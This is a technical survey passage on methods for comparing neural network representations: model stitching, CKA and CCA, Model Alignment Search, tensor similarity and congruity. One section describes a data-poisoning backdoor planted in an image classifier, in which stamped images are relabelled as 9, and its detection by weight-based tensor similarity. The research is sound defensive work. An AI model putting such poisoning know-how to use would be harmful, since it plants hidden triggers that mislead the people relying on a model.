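In model stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used to compare image classifiers, the researcher fits only the map between the two networks and leaves their weights unchanged. If $R_1$ stands for the first network's early layers, $S$ for the map and $T_2$ for the second network's later layers, the stitched network computes

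$$F(x) = T_2(S(R_1(x))).$$

If $F$ is about as accurate as the second network on its own, $S$ can translate the first network's activations into what the later layers need. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique for image classifiers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) used it to check whether similarity indices predict what later layers can use.

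They fitted the map in two ways. Direct matching uses least squares to bring the mapped activations as close as possible to the second network's own. Task-loss matching trains the map to make the stitched network reproduce the second network's outputs. Between convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, even the worst task-loss stitch kept 80% of the second network's accuracy. Direct matching failed badly at several layers, so the closest linear fit to a layer's activations can still be of little use to the second network's later layers.

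CKA did not reliably indicate how well a stitched network performed. Csiszárik and colleagues initialized the map between two networks' activations by least squares, then trained it on the task loss. The stitched network improved, but CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's activations fell. CCA stayed the same because it is invariant to invertible linear maps.

They also stitched a network to itself, starting with the identity map, which leaves the network unchanged. They then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the outputs correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary stitches between different networks of this type had an average CKA of 0.92. Because the map was deliberately trained to lower CKA, this result shows what the later layers can tolerate, not what usually happens.

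The opposite failure follows from rotation invariance. Rotating the output of a map that gives the highest possible CKA leaves CKA unchanged. Csiszárik and colleagues argue, without reporting an experiment, that most such rotations would ruin the stitched network, because a trained network's later layers don't work with arbitrarily rotated input. The color reader that output shape after a 90-degree rotation is a small example of this failure.

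### What the fitted map absorbs

A stitch can't detect a difference that its map can undo. An affine map can rotate, stretch, rescale and shift, so an affine stitch ignores the same transformations as CCA. It connects the layer $(3c, s)$ perfectly to readers built for $(c, 3s)$, and a rotated copy of $(3c, s)$ to readers built for the original.

It does detect a missing feature. If the first network has the layer $(3c, cs)$ and the second has readers for $(3c, s)$, the least-squares map outputs $(3c, 0)$, because shape is uncorrelated with both color and the product $cs$. The shape reader then gives 0 for every picture, although CKA between the two layers is 0.99.

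Narrowing the class of maps makes the test stricter. A map limited to rotation and uniform scaling can't undo uneven stretching or a constant shift, and one limited to reordering and rescaling individual units can't undo a rotation that mixes them. With no map, the test detects every difference that the later layers respond to, but it works only for networks that share a coordinate system, such as a model and its fine-tuned version. Independently trained networks fail it. When Csiszárik and colleagues left out the map between two copies of the ten-layer classifier, the cross-entropy between the stitched network's predictions and the second network's averaged 6.99, compared with 2.30 for giving all ten classes equal probability.

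Comparing classes of maps also gives a rough idea of how two networks differ. In the later layers of these classifiers, direct matching was as accurate with a rotation or reflection as with an arbitrary linear map, so stretching mattered little there. Direct matching lost most of its accuracy once the map was restricted to a few connections between units, with 80–90% of its entries zero, though task-loss matching still found a usable map.

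### Stitching on inputs that the first network confuses

Smith, Mannering and Marcu reported in 2025 that networks can be stitched together successfully even if they rely on different cues, such as color in one and shape in the other. The fitted map only has to turn one cue into the other on the inputs used, which it can do if both cues predict the answer.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by changing the inputs. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the first network's activations at the stitching layer almost equal those for the image. The second network may still respond quite differently to the two inputs. They fit the map on the synthetic inputs, using the second network's responses to those inputs as targets, and test it on ordinary images.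 If the second network responds similarly to the synthetic inputs and the original images, the map carries over to ordinary images. Otherwise, it has been fitted to the wrong targets.

In the earlier ReLU example, the original network confuses a purple square with a blue one, while the rotated network gives purple a color value of 3 and blue a value of 0. If the original network supplies the early layers and the researcher fits the map on purple squares in place of blue ones, the map learns to produce 3. It then also produces 3 for a blue square, where the rotated network would give 0. Ordinary stitching on the four pictures finds no difference. Neither does the new method with the networks in the opposite order, because the rotated network doesn't confuse blue with purple.

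Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several networks into one image classifier trained on ten kinds of object. One of these networks had learned from images in which a colored pixel revealed the class, and it performed only slightly better than chance without the pixel. Yet its deep layers appeared highly similar to the normal classifier's under ordinary stitching on images with the pixel. With synthetic inputs, its agreement with the normal classifier quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell much less when the two networks differed only in random seed.

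Poor synthetic images could also have caused the drop. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the map to the correct labels instead of the second network's responses. The results then resembled those of ordinary stitching, so the synthetic inputs still carried the information that the first network used.

The method requires 200 optimization steps for every training image, repeated for each network and layer that supplies the activations. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the true similarity, so they judged the method by whether its results matched intuition. One version of the method failed to identify a large vision transformer as similar to itself. The method's advantage comes from better inputs, since its map is still affine and it therefore cannot detect rotation, stretching, scale or shift.

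### Swapping parts of the activations

Stitching replaces a whole activation vector, whereas an interchange intervention replaces only the part that is supposed to carry some variable, such as color, to test whether the answer changes as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a single network uses variables that the researcher specifies in advance. It learns a rotation of the network's activations that puts each variable in its own few coordinates. To test a variable such as color, the researcher runs the network on a target input and a source input, copies the color coordinates from the source to the target, undoes the rotation and lets the network continue. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the answer expected if the network uses that variable.

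Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the procedure to swaps between networks. For two layers of equal width, the new activation vector in network 1 is

$$h' = Q_1^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,Q_1 h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q_2 h_{\text{source}}\right].$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are rotations or reflections, each multiplied by a scale factor, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates to copy. Grant trains $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ on swaps between the networks in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

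Suppose network 1 has the layer $(3c, s)$ and network 2 has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees. For a blue circle, network 2's activations are $(-1.41, -2.83)$, and $Q_2$ maps them back to $(-3, -1)$. Copying the color coordinate, $-3$, into network 1's activations for a red square changes $(3, 1)$ to $(-3, 1)$, which is the vector for a blue square. If network 1 then outputs "blue" and "square", one network's color coordinate can replace the other's.

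Like CKA, the method is therefore insensitive to rotation and overall scale. It can detect stretching if it swaps several features at once. For example, when network 2 has the layer $(c, 3s)$, no single factor can both enlarge the color and shrink the shape. The stretching goes undetected if only the color is swapped, because a factor of 3 corrects the mismatch, or if the readers use only the signs of the activations, because the mismatch then never changes an answer. The method can generally detect a constant shift too, because $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ can't subtract a constant, but only if the shift lies in the swapped coordinates and changes an answer.

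Grant tested the method on small networks that count. Each network read up to 20 object tokens followed by a trigger, then had to produce one response token for each object token. Some were GRUs, recurrent networks that pass a running state from one step to the next, and others were two-layer transformers. All reached over 99.99% accuracy.

Swaps between GRUs with different random seeds worked well at both the input embeddings and the hidden state, but RSA was low for the embeddings. The RSA score rose to nearly its maximum when Pearson correlation replaced Spearman. The low score was a false alarm caused by comparing ranks, not by an invariance.

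The CKA and RSA scores between a GRU and a transformer may have been too high. Swapping hidden states mostly failed, for a reason Grant knew from earlier work. A GRU has to store the count in its state, whereas these transformers compute it again at every step from the earlier tokens, so changing a transformer's hidden state at one step doesn't change its later count. Grant calls this only a potential overestimate because the two kinds of network may well arrange the inputs similarly. They differ in how the next step uses the activations, which neither index measures.

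Swaps can also be a stricter test than stitches. A stitch supplies the whole activation vector, so the map only has to produce one workable vector for each answer, and it may draw on activity that the first network never uses. In the counting GRUs, a stitch through two dimensions transferred the behavior almost perfectly, while swaps needed about four dimensions.

Researchers can restrict the swap to one variable, such as the number. Grant trained other GRUs to give the count modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a number variable in each, but swapping it between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swapping it within one network. A rotation and a single scale factor therefore cannot translate the number variable between networks trained on different tasks.

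The method requires labels for the behavior predicted after each swap. The researcher needs a hypothesis about the variables to produce these labels, unless the swap covers everything relevant to behavior. For $n$ networks, it needs $n$ matrices, whereas stitching every pair in both directions needs $n(n-1)$. The method can't guarantee that the swapped coordinates contain only the intended variable. It is also hard to apply to brain recordings, because researchers usually can't write activity back into a brain. Grant proposes training on recorded activity that should produce the predicted behavior, but checking the result would still require stimulating the brain.

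### Comparing weights with tensor similarity

All the tests so far depend on a set of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compute a similarity from the weights alone, for networks simple enough to allow it. In place of ReLU, these networks multiply two weighted sums in each hidden unit:

$$f(x) = D\left[(L\tilde x) \odot (R\tilde x)\right],$$

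where $\tilde x$ is the input with a constant 1 added, $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every output is then a polynomial in the inputs. Such a layer is called bilinear, and networks built from layers of this polynomial kind are called multilinear.

Different weights can give the same polynomial. One network might compute $cs$ with a single unit that multiplies $c$ by $s$. Another might use two units, since

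$$\tfrac14(c + s)^2 - \tfrac14(c - s)^2 = cs.$$

The weight matrices have different sizes, so we can't compare them entry by entry, but we can compare the coefficients of the polynomials once we write each product in a standard way. The first network's polynomial has coefficient 1 on $c \cdot s$ and 0 on $s \cdot c$, while the second's has $1/2$ on each. Averaging over the order of the factors gives $1/2$ and $1/2$ for both networks.

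Tensor similarity is a cosine between two such averaged tables of coefficients. It equals 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. The version in the experiments weights the coefficients so that the result is also the similarity of the outputs over all possible inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2\ \mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2}}.$$

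Because the functions are polynomials, the expected values have exact formulas and nobody has to sample any inputs.

The functions $f = cs$ and $g = cs + c^2$ differ by a constant on the four pictures, where $c^2$ is always 1, so CKA between their outputs is 1. Over Gaussian inputs, $\mathbb{E}[fg] = 1$, $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 4$, so tensor similarity is $1/2$. The four pictures include no pale or intermediate colors, for which $c^2$ would differ from 1.

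Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tried to detect a backdoor in a one-layer bilinear network that reads house numbers from the SVHN image set. Partway through training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and relabeled them as the digit 9. The network then classified 96% of stamped images as 9 and had 81% accuracy on clean test images. They compared saved copies of the network from before and after the change. The table gives the separation, which is the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods.

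| What the researchers compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity revealed the change without any stamped images, and restricting it to one output at a time pointed to the digit under attack. But outputs on stamped images gave the largest separation. Outputs on clean images missed the change mainly because none of those images contained the diamond, so this case is at least as much about unseen inputs as about invariance. Detection was also easy because the researchers had copies of the model from before and after the change, while someone who downloads a single suspicious model has nothing to compare it with.

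In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 8, then added 9, removed it and finally restored it. For the output that stands for 9, tensor similarity grouped together the training periods that included 9 and separated them sharply from those that didn't. CKA on the outputs showed the same changes much more faintly.

The Gaussian inputs are also a choice of data set, though an unusually broad one. On a small task with nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them. For the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always $-10$, the correlation was 0.61, apparently because many of the weights no longer affected the output but still counted toward the score.

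Tensor similarity can't be applied to most current networks, because ReLU, softmax and the usual normalization operations aren't polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without these operations on text, but it had fewer than 3 million parameters. In deep networks, averaging over every order of the factors would take too much computation, so they average within each layer separately. Two deep networks that compute the same function could therefore score below 1.

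The guarantee also applies only to the function a network computes, not to its mechanism. The network that computes $cs$ by multiplying the two features and the one that computes it by subtracting two squares have a tensor similarity of exactly 1. Detecting the difference between them requires comparing components within the networks.

### Comparing families of networks

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address mechanism more directly. They try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm for a task, without having to describe it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

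They approximate this by making variants of each network. They identify the components that don't belong to its circuit for the task and alter those, so the variants should still run the same algorithm. In each of $n$ rounds, they check for each network whether one variant's representations are at least as close to those of a sibling as to those of a variant of the other network. If $s$ is the number of times the sibling is at least as close, out of $2n$ comparisons, the score is

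$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the two families are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so $s$ is about $n$ and congruity is about 1. If the sibling is always closer, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0.

Congruity uses the variants to measure the distances that arise between networks running the same algorithm, then compares the distance between two given networks with those. An ordinary similarity score has no such baseline, so we can't tell from a CKA of 0.9 alone whether it is high for networks that run the same algorithm.

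Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, built a transformer for each procedure, and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Four procedures sorted the list and two relied on counting. Congruity was high between variants that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score seems to reflect how much the procedures differ.

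Sun and Toneva then compared language models on a task for which other researchers had already found circuits. The prompt introduces John and Mary and breaks off as John hands over a drink, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. GPT-2 models of different sizes reportedly share one circuit, and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

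The distance in these comparisons measures how well a linear map can turn each network's representations into the other's. It therefore largely ignores the linear changes that CCA ignores, so the method can't distinguish two algorithms whose representations differ only by such a change. The method also depends on a correct circuit for each network, because if the researcher alters a component that matters, the variants no longer run the same algorithm.

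Sun and Toneva also prove how far similar representations can support a claim about interpretation. In simplified form, the distance between two interpretations satisfies

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the representations and $\kappa_i$ is the largest distance between any two networks that fit interpretation $i$. A loose interpretation such as "sorts the list, then checks it" fits very different networks, so $\kappa$ is large and the bound says little even if the representations match perfectly. In the other direction, a large $d_{\text{repr}}$ does imply different interpretations, provided that the networks' outputs are close and small changes to a circuit cause only small changes to its representation. The proofs also assume that the relevant differences between circuits can be recovered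 from the representations, and this is exactly what fails when two circuits differ in something the representations don't show.

### Which test detects which difference

Tests based on a network's function can disagree with tests based on its activations when later weights cancel a change to a layer. For example, rotating a layer and adjusting the weights that read from it to cancel the rotation leaves tensor similarity at 1 but lowers the soft matching score between units. The right test depends on whether the researcher wants to count that rotation as a difference.

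In the table, "absorbed" means that the test gives a perfect result despite the difference. The column for stitching without a map assumes that the second network's later layers stay fixed, and the tensor similarity column applies only to multilinear networks. The last column lists measurements that need no access to the later layers.

| Hidden difference | Affine stitch | Model Alignment Search | Stitch without a map | Tensor similarity | Direct measurement |
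|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of basis | Absorbed | Absorbed | Detected if it changes the output | Detected if it changes the function | Soft matching |
| Scale of particular directions | Absorbed | Detected if the swap covers several directions and an answer changes | Detected if it changes the output | Detected if it changes the function | Procrustes distance |
| Overall scale | Absorbed | Absorbed | Detected if it changes the output | Detected unless the function only grows or shrinks by a constant factor | Ratio of the layers' norms |
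| Constant shift | Absorbed | Detected if it lies in the swapped coordinates and an answer changes | Detected if it changes the output | Detected if it changes the function | Average difference between activations, for networks with shared coordinates |
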